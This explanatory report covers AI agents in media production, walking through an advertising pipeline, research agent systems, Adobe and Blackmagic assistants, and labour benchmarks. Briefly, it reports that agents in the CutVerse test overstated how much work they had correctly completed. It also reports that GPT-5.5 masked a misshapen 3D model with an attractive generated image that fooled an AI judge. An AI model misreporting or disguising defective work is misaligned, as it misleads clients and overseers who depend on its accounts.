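# AI agents in video, design and other media production, and their effect on human work

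## What work goes into making media, and what does it mean to automate it?

Media production is the work of turning an idea or a client's order into finished video, animation, illustration or page layouts. Commissioned work starts with a brief, the client's written statement of what they want made, and ends with deliverables, the finished files the client receives. Operators, such as editors, animators and designers, use software or equipment to carry out the production steps in between.

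Computers have been taking over parts of this work for decades. Generative models, AI systems that produce new text, pictures, sound or video from a prompt or reference material, can now supply elements that people used to film, draw or record. AI agents can now attempt a whole commission. Given a goal, they plan the steps, operate the software and revise their own output. People disagree about whether operators lose work, pay or skill as a result, partly because some are talking about single steps and others about whole jobs.

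### One advertisement, from brief to delivery

Suppose a British drinks company wants a 30-second advertisement for television and phones, claiming that its lemonade has less sugar than rival brands.

The brief goes to an advertising agency, where an account executive deals with the client while an art director and a copywriter come up with the idea together. O'Reilly's *List of Acronyms* describes this division of roles. The pair produce a script and a storyboard, a series of drawings showing what each shot should contain. The approval process starts before filming. Clearcast, which checks British television advertisements, asks for the script and evidence for any claims (here, the sugar figures), and an answer takes about three working days, according to its *Clearance Process*. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, has a stricter rule about timing. Its *RTE Commercial Clearance Process* (2026)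 allows production to begin only after written approval.

The shoot comes next. A commercial producer handles budget, casting and locations and is the link between the agency and the crew. The director of photography lights and frames the shots, and a script supervisor notes every take so that the details match. The director has artistic control in a feature film, but the California Film Commission's *Film Industry Terminology* (2020) says that the director of a commercial must work within the agency's storyboard. For an animated version, drawing and modelling replace the shoot. *AnimAgents* (2025), which drew on interviews with 12 creative directors and independent animators, describes five stages before animation proper: ideation, script, design, storyboard and animatic (the storyboard timed out as a rough film). Revisions send work back to earlier stages.

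Next, an assistant makes the footage usable. According to APA's *Offline Glossary* (2021), from the trade body for British advertising producers, the assistant loads low-resolution copies of the footage, renames and sorts them, marks up notes from the set, synchronises the sound and flags anything missing. The editor then selects the best takes. Most editors watch everything, so eight hours of footage takes a little over eight hours to watch and mark. After that, the editor builds the rough cut, the first complete assembly, which usually runs too long and has temporary music, rough effects and often the editor's own voice as a stand-in for the narrator. The editor and director trim it to a fine cut of exactly 30 seconds, which the production company, agency and client must all approve.

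Visual effects have their own production chain. A visual effects editor sends the shots that need effects to an outside company, tracks them and puts the finished versions back into the edit. Inside that company, the work passes between modellers, riggers (who build the controls that make a digital figure move), animators, lighting artists and compositors, who combine separately made image elements into one shot. Compositing often depends on rotoscoping, which means tracing an object frame by frame to separate it from its background, and junior artists do much of this tracing.

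Finishing comes next, and ScreenSkills' *Picture Pipeline*, a British training module on film and television, lists its steps in order. A conform editor reconnects the cut to the original high-resolution files. An online editor repairs dead pixels, removes reflections of the crew and adds titles. A colourist balances the shots and sets the look. Meanwhile, a sound house replaces the temporary sound effects and mixes the track. On a small job, one person may cover several of these roles.

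The lemonade company also needs a widescreen version for television and square and vertical versions for social media. Making these takes some judgment, because a vertical frame cuts off part of the picture and the edit may have to change to compensate. Software then measures loudness and video levels and tests for flashing that could trigger seizures, while a person watches each version in real time for faults the software might miss. Clearcast also checks the final file before it goes to the broadcasters.

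This ordered chain of steps and hand-offs is called the pipeline. Late changes create extra work throughout it. If the client asks for a different shot after the cut is locked, somebody has to redo or amend the conform, and colour, sound, graphics and effects may all need realigning.

A design job goes through similar stages with fewer people. *Graphic Designers*, an entry in the US Labor Department's occupational database, O*NET OnLine, lists 19 tasks, including researching the audience, conferring with clients, making rough sketches, creating layouts, reviewing them and preparing files for the printer. According to the careers guide Vault, the designer generally presents two or three preliminary designs, and the client may reject them all.

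### A tool, a generative model and an agent

"Using AI" on the lemonade advertisement could mean at least three different things.

Automating media work could mean using a tool for one step. For example, denoising software cleans up grainy footage, and captioning software turns speech into timed text. The steps before and after stay the same. Visual effects companies have used machine learning this way for years, according to *The limits of disruption* (Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 12 effects artists and 26 news articles from the first half of 2025. One senior artist estimated that AI rotoscoping gets about 75 percent of the way to a finished result, and a skilled person refines the rest.

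A single element made by a generative model can replace many steps of production. A generated kitchen for the lemonade family to sit in replaces the work of the location scout and set dresser, and some of the lighting. But effects studios build images in layers so they can adjust one without changing the others. Artists told Narayan and colleagues that generated images come "baked in", so if the sky is right but the middle distance is wrong, the operator has to generate the whole image again. Newer models may have eased this problem, but it shows why a good-looking image can still be hard to use in a production pipeline.

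An agent chains the steps together. In *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe that a video generator leaves most of a job's decisions open, including which shots the brief calls for, whether the same face persists from scene to scene, which take is good enough, and what a correction must leave unchanged. They call video generation agentic when the results so far inform what the system does next. In *VibeVideoAgent* (2026), the agent's guidance covers steps from reading the brief, through a small test render of the riskiest part, to checking the exact file for delivery. *Better Call CineCrew* (2026) names its software modules after a film crew, with a Showrunner, an Art Department and a Dailies Reviewer. These names are a little misleading, because a module's work can be much narrower than the job it is named after. The Cinematographer module, for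 example, helps turn a plan into written instructions for a generator, which is only a small part of what a cinematographer does on a set.

The difference affects when a person checks the work. Someone using a tool normally sees the result of each step before the next begins. In what *Economic Impacts of GenAI on Structure of Work* calls an AI chain, AI runs several steps in a row and a person verifies only the last output. According to the paper, a firm may sensibly give AI a step that people do better if AI is well suited to the steps on either side, because stopping for a human in the middle adds a cost. The steps that AI currently does better than people are therefore a poor guide to which steps people will keep.

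### A job as a bundle of tasks

O*NET OnLine's *Film and Video Editors* lists 22 tasks. Some are close to clerical, such as verifying time codes, while others call for taste, such as choosing the most effective shot of a scene. Several are mostly talking, such as conferring with producers, holding screenings for the director and supervising other staff. One person does many of these tasks for practical reasons. For example, if the client wants a warmer ending to a lemonade ad, the editor who watched all eight hours of footage knows where to find a better smile, while anyone else would have to watch it again.

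*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) argues that labour markets price jobs rather than tasks, so AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to separate a task from the job, as well as on whether AI can perform it. Radiology is a popular example. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that machines would displace radiologists. According to a talk summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, radiology is now among the best-paid medical specialties, with record hiring, and the job also involves talking to patients, consulting surgeons and deciding hard cases. The example is encouraging for editors, but perhaps less so for freelancers who sell individual logos to strangers. Regulation and growing demand can also protect a job, and these freelancers may have neither.

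Pay also depends on which tasks remain after automation. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, retells a comparison by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both once spent much of their time on routine checking and arithmetic, which computers took over. Wages rose for the accounting clerks because their remaining work consisted of harder problems. They fell for the inventory clerks because more people could do the work that was left. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains that automating a job's most demanding task can raise employment while lowering pay, because more people can then do the job.

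Bundling tasks into one job does not protect all workers equally. According to *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, the forces that preserve a senior job can do so even as the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. In video editing, for example, the editor would keep their job while the assistant who sorted the footage would lose theirs.

The effect of automation also depends on how a role's work is split between making and judging. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) divides each role into execution tasks, which produce something, and evaluation tasks, which assess it. In its worked comparison of two occupations, a 10 percent fall in demand for human execution cuts total human labour by 7.5 percent in one and 5.7 percent in the other, because execution makes up more of the first occupation's labour. A rotoscoping artist would be closer to the first occupation,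 and a creative director closer to the second.

### When cheaper work means more work

*Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, provides the usual framework for assessing the overall effect. It treats production as a set of tasks, each done either by people or by capital, meaning machines and software. Automation moves tasks from people to capital, which on its own reduces the demand for labour. This is the displacement effect. Automation also has a productivity effect, which increases demand for labour: the product gets cheaper to make, buyers may order more of it, and the tasks people still do grow in volume. New tasks for people can also appear, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. For example, the role of digital imaging technician, who backs up and verifies camera files on set, emerged only when productions moved from film stock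 to digital cameras.

The three forces need not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower employment growth of the three decades before their article to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Their evidence covers whole industries and is too coarse to settle anything about video editors, but the net effect on editors' work also depends on the relative sizes of these three forces.

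Take a studio that makes 30 videos a year at 100 human hours each, or 3,000 hours in all. AI cuts the human time to 60 hours a video. Thirty videos now need 1,800 hours. To get back to 3,000, the studio needs 50 orders, an increase of two thirds. With 40 orders, output is up by a third and human hours are still down by a fifth. In general, if AI removes a share *s* of the hours per video, orders must grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep total hours level:

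| Human hours saved per video | Growth in orders needed to keep total hours level |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

New tasks reduce the number of orders needed. If each video also needs ten hours of checking that nobody did before, the time per video rises to 70 hours and the studio needs only about 43 orders.

Whether the orders come depends on price. If labour is the only cost, at $50 an hour, and the studio passes on the whole saving, the price of a video drops from $5,000 to $3,000, and 50 videos bring in the same $150,000 that 30 did. Total hours therefore hold steady only if clients as a group keep spending as much as before. If the studio keeps some of the saving, or AI fees use up part of it, the price falls by less and clients have less reason to order more. Christopher Nichols of the software company Chaos, whom Narayan and colleagues quote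 from the trade press, expects "fewer artists per project but more projects in general". He may well be right, but employment could still rise, fall or stay level.

### Displacement and deskilling

Displacement is the loss of tasks, orders or jobs that people previously had because a machine now does the work. Deskilling has three senses:

- The skill that a job demands can fall.
- The skill that a worker keeps can fall.
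- The skill that newcomers are able to acquire can fall.

A machine's ability to do a task establishes none of these. Displacement first requires somebody to use the machine. Executives quoted in the trade press said AI was automating rotoscoping, yet a junior artist told Narayan and colleagues, "I'm still rotoing". Even if a studio adopts the tool, new orders may fill the hours it saves, or the job's other tasks may keep the job in place.

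Pay can also fall because clients say they could use AI, even if they don't use it. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in 2025. One, a marketer, described clients who offered less for a project because they said they could do it with AI too. This is a second-hand account from a small sample, but it describes an effect that tests of AI's abilities would not measure.

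Whether workers lose skills also depends only loosely on what the machine can do. The accounting clerks lost routine tasks, and their job became more demanding. A colourist who lets software match the shots may keep a trained eye by checking the results, or may stop looking closely. The worry for newcomers is more specific, because people learn by doing tasks such as sorting footage and making simple logos. Of the 16 freelancers who told Hasan that AI was replacing work, five thought it was replacing less skilled workers, such as beginners, and three thought it was replacing "basic" tasks. Hasan infers that losing those tasks would close the route by which beginners become experts. That inference still needs to be tested, and a studio could still have juniors sort footage if it were willing to pay for their time.

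## How does an AI agent produce a video or a design?

An agent making a video either edits existing footage or generates new footage. Both involve planning, choosing shots and putting them in order, but they tend to fail in different ways. For example, an editing agent may pick the wrong clip, while a generating agent may change a character's face between shots.

In both cases the agent needs a harness, the program that gives an AI model its tools and carries out its commands. The harness lets the model open files, cut clips and render the video (compute the finished frames). In *AgenticVBench* (2026), a test of 100 post-production tasks written by experts, the harness affected both the agents' scores and the kinds of mistakes they made.

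### Editing existing footage

In *Unified Agentic Video Editing Across Levels of Complexity and Creativity*, Nath, Ferres and colleagues (2026) describe a system developed at the media group Bertelsmann. It makes previews, summaries and trailers from television episodes. They tried it on five episodes of one scripted series.

The work starts with an index, which software builds by transcribing the dialogue and describing the footage at three levels. The episode entry covers plotlines and tone, the scene entries cover characters and mood, and the shot entries cover framing, action and camera movement. Timestamps link the scenes and shots to the video. The agent works mostly from this text because a model can read text faster and more cheaply than it can process video.

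Mistakes in the index affect every later step. If an entry describes a nervous smile as a happy one, the agent may put it in a happy scene, and if no entry mentions the smile, the agent will probably never find it. An editor can correct the entries before cutting starts, although checking descriptions of hundreds of shots takes time. Models also often misjudge when an event begins and ends. *Auto-Director* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by printing a shot number and a time on sample frames, so that the model can read them from the picture. The agent in *VIVID* (2026) can recheck particular parts of the footage when a decision requires it.

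How much planning comes next depends on the product. A preview needs only two requests to a language model. The first labels each scene's role in the story, such as setup, escalation or climax. The second picks a continuous stretch of about the right length that is exciting, makes sense on its own, and doesn't reveal the ending or cut anyone off mid-sentence. When Nath and colleagues removed these instructions, AI judges found the previews about as tempting to click on, but more of them spoiled the story. Written instructions are therefore an important way for a person to guide the agent, which may otherwise favor excitement over other things the client wants.

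A summary of an episode follows a longer, fixed series of steps. A model ranks the plotlines and chooses shots that introduce the characters. It then splits a narrated description of each plotline into short moments and finds one to three shots for each. If the narrator describes a promotion and then a conversation, the shots should show them in that order. A clip can match the words and still be wrong, such as when it shows the right character in the wrong scene, so an editor who knows the episode should check the pairings. The summaries conveyed the plot well enough that a model given one answered 96 percent of questions about the episode correctly, compared with 69 percent without it.

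For the trailers, Nath and colleagues did not prescribe the steps. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a goal, the index and the editing tools they had built for the simpler jobs. The agent worked out a procedure with 24 steps and 52 requests to AI models. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Plan the story around lines of dialogue, check that every quoted line is really in the episode, and lock the list.
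2. Test whether software can separate each line from the background music, listen to alternatives and rebuild the list from usable lines.
3. Choose shots to go with the dialogue and write a timeline, which specifies the exact frames where each clip starts and ends.
4. Lay out stills of every chosen shot on contact sheets and make substitutions.
5. Generate music, select the best pieces, replace weak ones, and choose a narrator's voice.
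6. Render the clips, add titles, mix the sound, set the loudness and check that the narration is intelligible.

The early checks are useful because language models sometimes invent quotations, and a line with loud music under it is hard to reuse with a different track. But once the dialogue is locked, a dull choice at the start shapes everything after it. Small risks also add up over a long chain. If each of 24 steps had a 98 percent chance of going right and nothing corrected the errors, the whole chain would go right only about 62 percent of the time. Nath and colleagues mention accumulating errors as a risk but did not study them systematically.

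An editor could step in most usefully while the plan is still a list of dialogue, or when the contact sheets show all the shots at once. Nath and colleagues tested a version that ran as a fixed chain of scripts with no chat window. They suggest adding one so that an editor can ask for another line or a different title card and see the result immediately.

The finished trailers had more than 100 clips on average and cost a median of $3.05 each. AI judges unanimously rated them more tempting than the summaries, and editors at the company gave positive feedback. This is fairly weak evidence of quality, because the judges did not compare the trailers with professionally cut ones, and the editors did not score them systematically.

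Late changes can disrupt the rest of the edit. Fan and colleagues point out that if a shot appears several times, its replacement has to reach every position. *Cassette-Editor* (Zeng and Zhong, 2026) lets a person and an agent work on the same timeline with a shared undo history, and the software automatically makes the other changes that each edit requires. When Zeng and Zhong turned off these automatic changes, the agent passed 199 of 232 trials involving linked elements, down from 230.

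### Generating new footage

When there is no footage, the agent starts with the story. *AnimAgents* describes a system, built after interviews with animators, that turns a brief into a storyboard. A Core Agent manages the project and assigns work to four specialised agents, for ideas, scripts, design and art. These agents don't communicate directly with one another. They send their work to the Core Agent, which checks it against the instructions and earlier decisions and returns anything that doesn't match.

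In one session, a creator worked from a brief for a five-minute animation about a "dream architect". The creator chose one of three story concepts and asked for three characters, which the Design Agent drew. Before starting the script, the creator went back and made one of the architect's experiences darker. The Scripting Agent wrote an outline and a list of scenes, then broke one scene into shots, which the Art Agent drew using the earlier character designs. The Core Agent asks for approval before major steps. The user can also change a single element, such as one character, without changing the rest.

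Passing everything through a coordinator can introduce mistakes. One user wanted a hero image, a single picture that sets the look of the film, and got a character design. Another supplied a full script, received a shot list that departed from it, and went directly to the Scripting Agent instead. Still, the system seems to have changed what people used their messages for. Sixteen professional creators tried both *AnimAgents* and a simpler system with one agent. Corrections made up 40 percent of their messages with the simpler system and 30 percent with *AnimAgents*, while instructions about the work's overall direction rose from about 10 to 22 percent.

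The next steps turn the plan into video. *A Text-Native Interface for Generative Video Authoring* (Liu, Dontcheva and Li, 2026) presents Doki, a program in which the video is a text document. A sentence describes a shot, and a paragraph describes a sequence of shots.

The user, or an agent, first defines the characters and places. For a film about a corgi at an airport, "@corgi" might stand for a reference picture and a description of a dog with golden-brown and white fur. Every shot that mentions @corgi then uses both. Otherwise, creators have to describe the dog again for each shot, and its appearance tends to drift. The definition is a good place to intervene because one correction applies to every shot that uses it, but the existing shots are then out of date. Doki marks them with a red dot, and somebody has to decide which to generate again.

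Each shot begins as a still image, which becomes the first frame of a video clip. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $0.04 for an image and $3.20 for a clip, so rejecting a bad composition at the still stage is 80 times cheaper. Within a paragraph, each new shot also uses the previous image as a reference, which helps continuity. The user can generate several versions, drag the preferred one to the front, trim the clips and export the assembled video.

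A good still does not guarantee a good clip, though. Ten people used Doki for a week, and nine said the results often failed to match their prompts. One described dogs disappearing mid-run and people brushing the air instead of the animals. Participants usually responded by generating the shot again, and they made about 45 images and 20 clips in an average session. Sound was also awkward, because music that runs across several paragraphs does not fit neatly into a document divided into shots.

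Text is a poor way to specify where things go in a shot. *PrevizWhiz* (Hu, Brudy et al., 2026) lets filmmakers first build a rough 3D scene with simple figures, lights and a camera path. They then choose how strictly the generated pictures should follow that layout, and can add a reference video for gestures or facial expressions. This takes more preparation than typing a sentence, but it gives filmmakers control over composition before paying to generate a clip.

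Four of the ten participants said they gradually handed over more of the work as they got used to Doki. One made the first video mostly by hand, mixed manual work and AI for the second, and by the last was just telling the agent what to do. Six relied almost entirely on Doki's agents, including one who didn't really read the agent's scripts and judged the images instead. Two animators preferred to work without the agents. Liu and colleagues attribute the growing reliance partly to trust and partly to an interface that makes delegation easy.

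The sample was small, four participants worked for the same organisation as the researchers, and most of the videos lasted less than 90 seconds. A professional with a demanding client might keep control of more steps. Still, the study shows that giving people the chance to intervene offers little protection if they stop using it.

### A second agent as critic

Some systems add a critic, an agent that inspects the result and sends faulty parts back. Auto-Director, which assembles factual videos from existing footage, has a particularly clear version. Its critic gives each scene two scores from 1 to 5. One measures how well the footage matches the narration, and the other covers composition and timing. If either score is too low, the critic names the problem and chooses one of four remedies:

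| Problem | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The clip is wrong but the library has a better one | The system searches again with a more precise description |
| The library has no suitable clip | The Planning Agent rewrites the narration to suit the available footage |
| The picture is cluttered or cuts off the subject | The Editor Agent changes the crop or layout |
| A cut is abrupt or a shot is the wrong length | The Editor Agent adjusts the timing |

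The system freezes scenes that pass, so later revisions cannot damage them. The process ends when every scene passes or the system reaches its revision limit. If it reaches the limit, the video may still contain scenes that failed, and a person should look at those first.

This arrangement limits how much errors accumulate, but it can miss some. The critic judges scenes separately, so it may miss a problem that only appears across the whole video, such as three slow scenes in a row. It also compares the footage with the script, so footage of a battle could still get a high score if the narration gives the wrong year. Auto-Director tries to prevent such factual errors at the planning stage by allowing only facts that its retrieved sources support.

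Revision can also make things worse. *What to Change, What to Keep* (2026) describes an agent that edits existing video and saves each successful attempt. Its critic compares the new version with the original and the request, then gives written feedback instead of a score. For example, if the wrong person ends up in the red coat, a new prompt may be enough, but if a prop has vanished, the agent may need to go back to an earlier version. When the agent runs out of attempts, it picks the best saved version, which need not be the latest.

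A critic can detect technical faults more easily than it can judge taste. *Timeline-Bench* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) examined how agents reviewed their own work on 56 editing assignments. The agents saw footage mainly as stills and transcripts, and they checked their renders for defects rather than craft. Most of the unsuccessful videos met the technical and written requirements and failed only on quality. A black frame is easier to detect from a still than a pause that runs slightly too long. A person watching the whole video at normal speed can catch that kind of problem and tell the agent which parts to leave alone.

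### From a design brief to an editable layout

Suppose the lemonade company from the earlier example also wants a printed poster. An agent could make one in five steps, with a designer able to step in at each:

| Step | Typical failure | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| List what the brief requires | The agent leaves out the small print for the sugar claim | Correct the list before any design work starts |
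| Choose a size and rough layout | Everything on the page competes for attention | Choose between two or three sketches |
| Find or generate the picture | The bottle has the wrong shape or a garbled label | Supply a photograph of the real product |
| Place the text, logo and picture | The headline covers the bottle or runs out of its box | Move and resize the elements |
| Check and export the file | The poster looks right on screen but prints badly | Inspect the layers and a printed proof |

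The agent could deliver a flat image, in which the text, logo and bottle are all part of one grid of pixels, or an editable file, in which they remain separate. Both have to look right, but an editable file also has to keep working when somebody changes it.

If the client wants a longer headline, the designer needs real text in a font they have permission to use, rather than a picture of letters, and a text box that can grow. If the designer moves the bottle, the background behind it has to be finished. If the company changes its shade of yellow, one adjustment should ideally update every yellow element. A poster can lack all of these and still look right, so a critic that looks only at the rendered image can miss the problems. Effects artists make a similar complaint when they say that generated images come "baked in".

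Zeng and Zhong gave their agent requests that came close to breaking the rules for a valid video timeline. The agent passed 46 of 48 trials when software checked each edit against those rules and repaired mistakes, and only 10 without that software. The requests were deliberately awkward, and a page layout has different rules, but the result suggests that a capable model still needs a good deal of support to produce files that other people can edit.

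### Assistants in professional software

Adobe and Blackmagic Design both make professional editing software. In 2026, Adobe built its own assistant into its programs, while Blackmagic opened its editing program to assistants from other companies.

Adobe (2026) announced in June that it was adding its assistant to Premiere (video editing), Photoshop (images), Illustrator (drawing), InDesign (page layout) and Frame.io (reviewing work). WinBuzzer's *Adobe Opens Creative Cloud AI Assistant Public Beta* (2026) lists cleaning up layers and checking layouts among the assistant's tasks in the design programs. These are useful jobs on an existing file, but much narrower than producing a complete layout from a brief. By September, users could also try controlling After Effects, Adobe's animation and effects program, with plain-language instructions. Digital Production's *Adobe Puts a Prompt Layer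 Across Pro Video* (2026) gives the example of reorganising a motion-graphics project.

The Premiere assistant can do much of the editing. Adobe's *Premiere AI Assistant FAQs*, updated in November, lists sorting and labelling footage, processing transcripts, assembling a first cut, making captions, reframing shots and adjusting colour. The assistant can also generate new video. It works through Premiere's own tools, so the editor gets an ordinary project and can step back through the changes in the normal undo history.

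Users can choose how often the assistant stops for approval:

- It can ask before every action.
- It can ask only before writing files to disk or generating media, and make other edits freely.
- It can carry out everything without asking.

The middle setting guards against unwanted files and spending on generated clips, but it would not stop the assistant from choosing a poor take. Adobe tells users that the results are as safe as if they had pressed all the buttons themselves. That is reasonable for individual operations, but the assistant also chooses which operations to perform.

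Blackmagic's program, DaVinci Resolve, also has AI tools for single steps. Version 21 can generate speech and search footage for an object or a spoken word, according to TVBEurope's *Blackmagic Design releases major DaVinci Resolve upgrade*. The search returns whole clips, so the editor still has to decide which part to use.

Newsshooter's *Blackmagic Design DaVinci Resolve 21.1* lists a built-in MCP server among the additions in version 21.1, released in September. The server gives outside AI assistants a standard way to use the program's functions. The update also lets scripts read transcripts with speaker names and timings, align clips, add transitions and even out sound levels. AV Technology's *DaVinci Resolve Update* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude as one of the compatible assistants and lists possible uses, including organising media and rendering in batches.

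A direct connection helps because agents are still clumsy with software designed for people. Gupta and colleagues found that a model did much worse when it operated Resolve with a mouse and keyboard than when it used written commands. *CutVerse* (2026), a test of agents that operate editing programs on screen, found that they appeared to complete more work than they had carried out correctly. An editor should therefore check the project before relying on an agent's report that the job is done.

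Both companies present their assistants as help with repetitive work. Adobe's *More time to spend on your craft* (2026) lists jobs such as organising files and preparing exports. Blackmagic's Simon Hall makes a similar case in Priestley's *How AI assistants are speeding up post production* (2026), saying that creative decisions stay with editors. The division is less clear in practice, because Adobe's list also includes assembling a first cut, which involves choosing between takes. An editor who starts from the assistant's version can replace any shot, but may never watch the takes it left out.

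## How much commissioned work can agents finish alone?

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. By July 2026, the best agent could finish about one project in six to a standard a client would accept, up from one in 40 in October 2025. On Timeline-Bench, a video-editing test from September 2026, the best agent completed about one assignment in four.

Both tests measure whether an agent can do a whole commission without help.

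### Freelance projects judged against a professional's work

The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 freelancers from the job platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects, including some from outside Upwork, and kept 240.

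The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video and animation, graphic design, illustration, audio, architecture and 3D modelling. Each includes a brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the freelancer's finished work. The median time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200, but a few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

Three people compare each agent's deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. They can forgive small flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

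The judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence that their scores are reliable, because nearly every project failed and judges who rejected everything would have agreed perfectly. The rechecks are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success and found no wrongly rejected work in a random sample of 50 projects. However, the judges knew which version was the AI's, which may have made them harsher.

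The best published scores rose as follows. The project counts come from multiplying each rate by 240.

| Agent | Published | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

In the first round, many agents failed in basic ways. Judges found poor quality in 46 percent of deliverables, missing parts in 36 percent, damaged or unusable files in 18 percent and inconsistencies in 15 percent. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered eight seconds of video to a client who had ordered eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next.

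The successes were mostly in audio and still images. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. Manus made two acceptable Halloween advertisements for Facebook from a client's recipe photographs. These commissions involve much less coordination than an animated film does.

Some of the later improvement came from giving the agents more resources. In the first round, agents had a spending limit of $30 per project, and some had only an hour. In July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise their work. The spending limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Better models probably still account for much of the rise, because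 Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75 percent when it already had a longer time limit and more software.

Fable 5's score also appears as 16.1 percent, including in the newsletter Import AI (2026), because its test was interrupted. The US government restricted access to the model after the testers had evaluated 218 of the 240 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. 新智元's Chinese report *AI打工大排行* (2026) says the missing 22 were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. Thirty-five successes out of 218 gives 16.1 percent, and 38 out of 240 gives 15.8 percent, so the later 15.8 percent figure probably includes three successes from the missing projects.

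The July leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives each agent one overall score, with no separate scores for video, design or audio. The 15.8 percent score therefore can't be taken as the success rate for video, especially as the early successes were concentrated in other kinds of work. The leaderboard also predates models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so its top score probably understates what agents could do by the end of 2026.

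### The tree-care advertisement

One commission is a roughly 60-second animated advertisement for "Skyline Tree Services". The client wants a flat, two-dimensional video that takes viewers through the company's tree-care process and makes them trust the company. The only file supplied is a recording of the narrator.

The agent therefore has to work out all the pictures from the words. It needs to find where each sentence starts and ends, decide what to show, and draw the people, trees and equipment in a consistent style. Next it has to animate the drawings in time with the voice, so that a customer meets the tree surgeon while the narrator talks about the consultation. It then adds any lettering, joins the scenes and exports a video of the right length.

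Gemini 2.5 Pro failed what appears to be the same commission in the first round. Newer models did noticeably better. The Center for AI Safety compared versions by Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the professional's and found smoother animation that matched the narration more closely. It still concluded that a client would not accept Fable 5's video as finished work.

On the Remote Labor Index, that video gets the same score as an empty file. But a tree-care company with a small budget might be happy with a smooth but slightly amateurish advertisement if the alternative were none at all. An animator could also fix the weak scenes in the agent's version, which might be quicker than starting again. The automation rate doesn't measure either of these uses.

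### AI judges were too generous

Paying people to inspect hundreds of videos and 3D models is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge. The agent opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its threshold until it matched human judges on four older models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3 percent. They then tried it on two newer models:

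| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge's figure for GPT-5.5 is equivalent to accepting 43 projects, while people accepted 15. At least 28 of the judge's 43 acceptances, or about two thirds, were therefore wrong by the human standard.

For one bathroom design, for example, the client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. To catch the deception, a judge has to open the model in the right program and look around it. Agents are still weak at operating such programs, so an AI judge can miss the same things as the AI worker.

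The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a developer tell whether a new version is better than the last. But it is a poor way to estimate how much work clients would accept. Its error also grew as the deliverables got better-looking, so a judge that was accurate for last year's agents may need recalibrating for this year's.

### Longer jobs were not harder for agents

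In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI. Researchers use this pattern to summarise a model's ability as a "time horizon", the length of task it can reliably complete. If media work followed the same pattern, agents would probably take over two-hour jobs before week-long ones.

When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they took a professional, the AI success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the jobs got longer, rather than falling. For example, current models could not transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly. But they could finish some digital art in minutes, work that would take a person hours.

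This makes it harder to predict which media workers will face competition first. The type of work seems to matter more than its length, at least for projects in this test. However, the best model had only 38 successes, which leaves few examples for estimating a trend, and the project lengths are based on hours the professionals reported themselves.

### Editing raw footage

The Remote Labor Index covers so many kinds of work that few of its projects involve editing existing footage. Timeline-Bench covers this job much more closely. Its 56 assignments include about 33 hours of footage. Gupta and colleagues bought 11 of the assignments from a company that sells practice footage, took 15 from a public collection of editing exercises and commissioned 30 from a professional editing agency.

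One assignment is to cut a 60-second brand story from about four hours of material, mostly interviews. Another is to make a travel commercial about Delhi from 603 photographs and 15 seconds of camera footage. The finished videos run from 25 seconds to a little over five minutes. Agents had up to five hours for each assignment but typically finished in under an hour.

To complete an assignment, a video has to pass four kinds of test:

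- Delivery tests check that the file exists and has the right picture format, length and sound.
- Content tests reject obvious failures, such as a video that is mostly silent or repeats more than a second of footage.
- Brief tests check specific requests, such as including a line of dialogue or keeping scenes in order.
- A quality test compares the video with a human editor's version.

Three AI models carry out the quality test. The previous results may raise doubts about this approach, but Gupta and colleagues calibrated the test with much more human evidence. Forty-three video editors watched pairs of videos in full, without knowing which was the AI's, and chose one from each pair, producing 2,582 usable judgments. When the researchers set the pass mark using only the other agents' results, an agent's completion rate differed from its win-or-tie rate among the editors by three percentage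 points on average.

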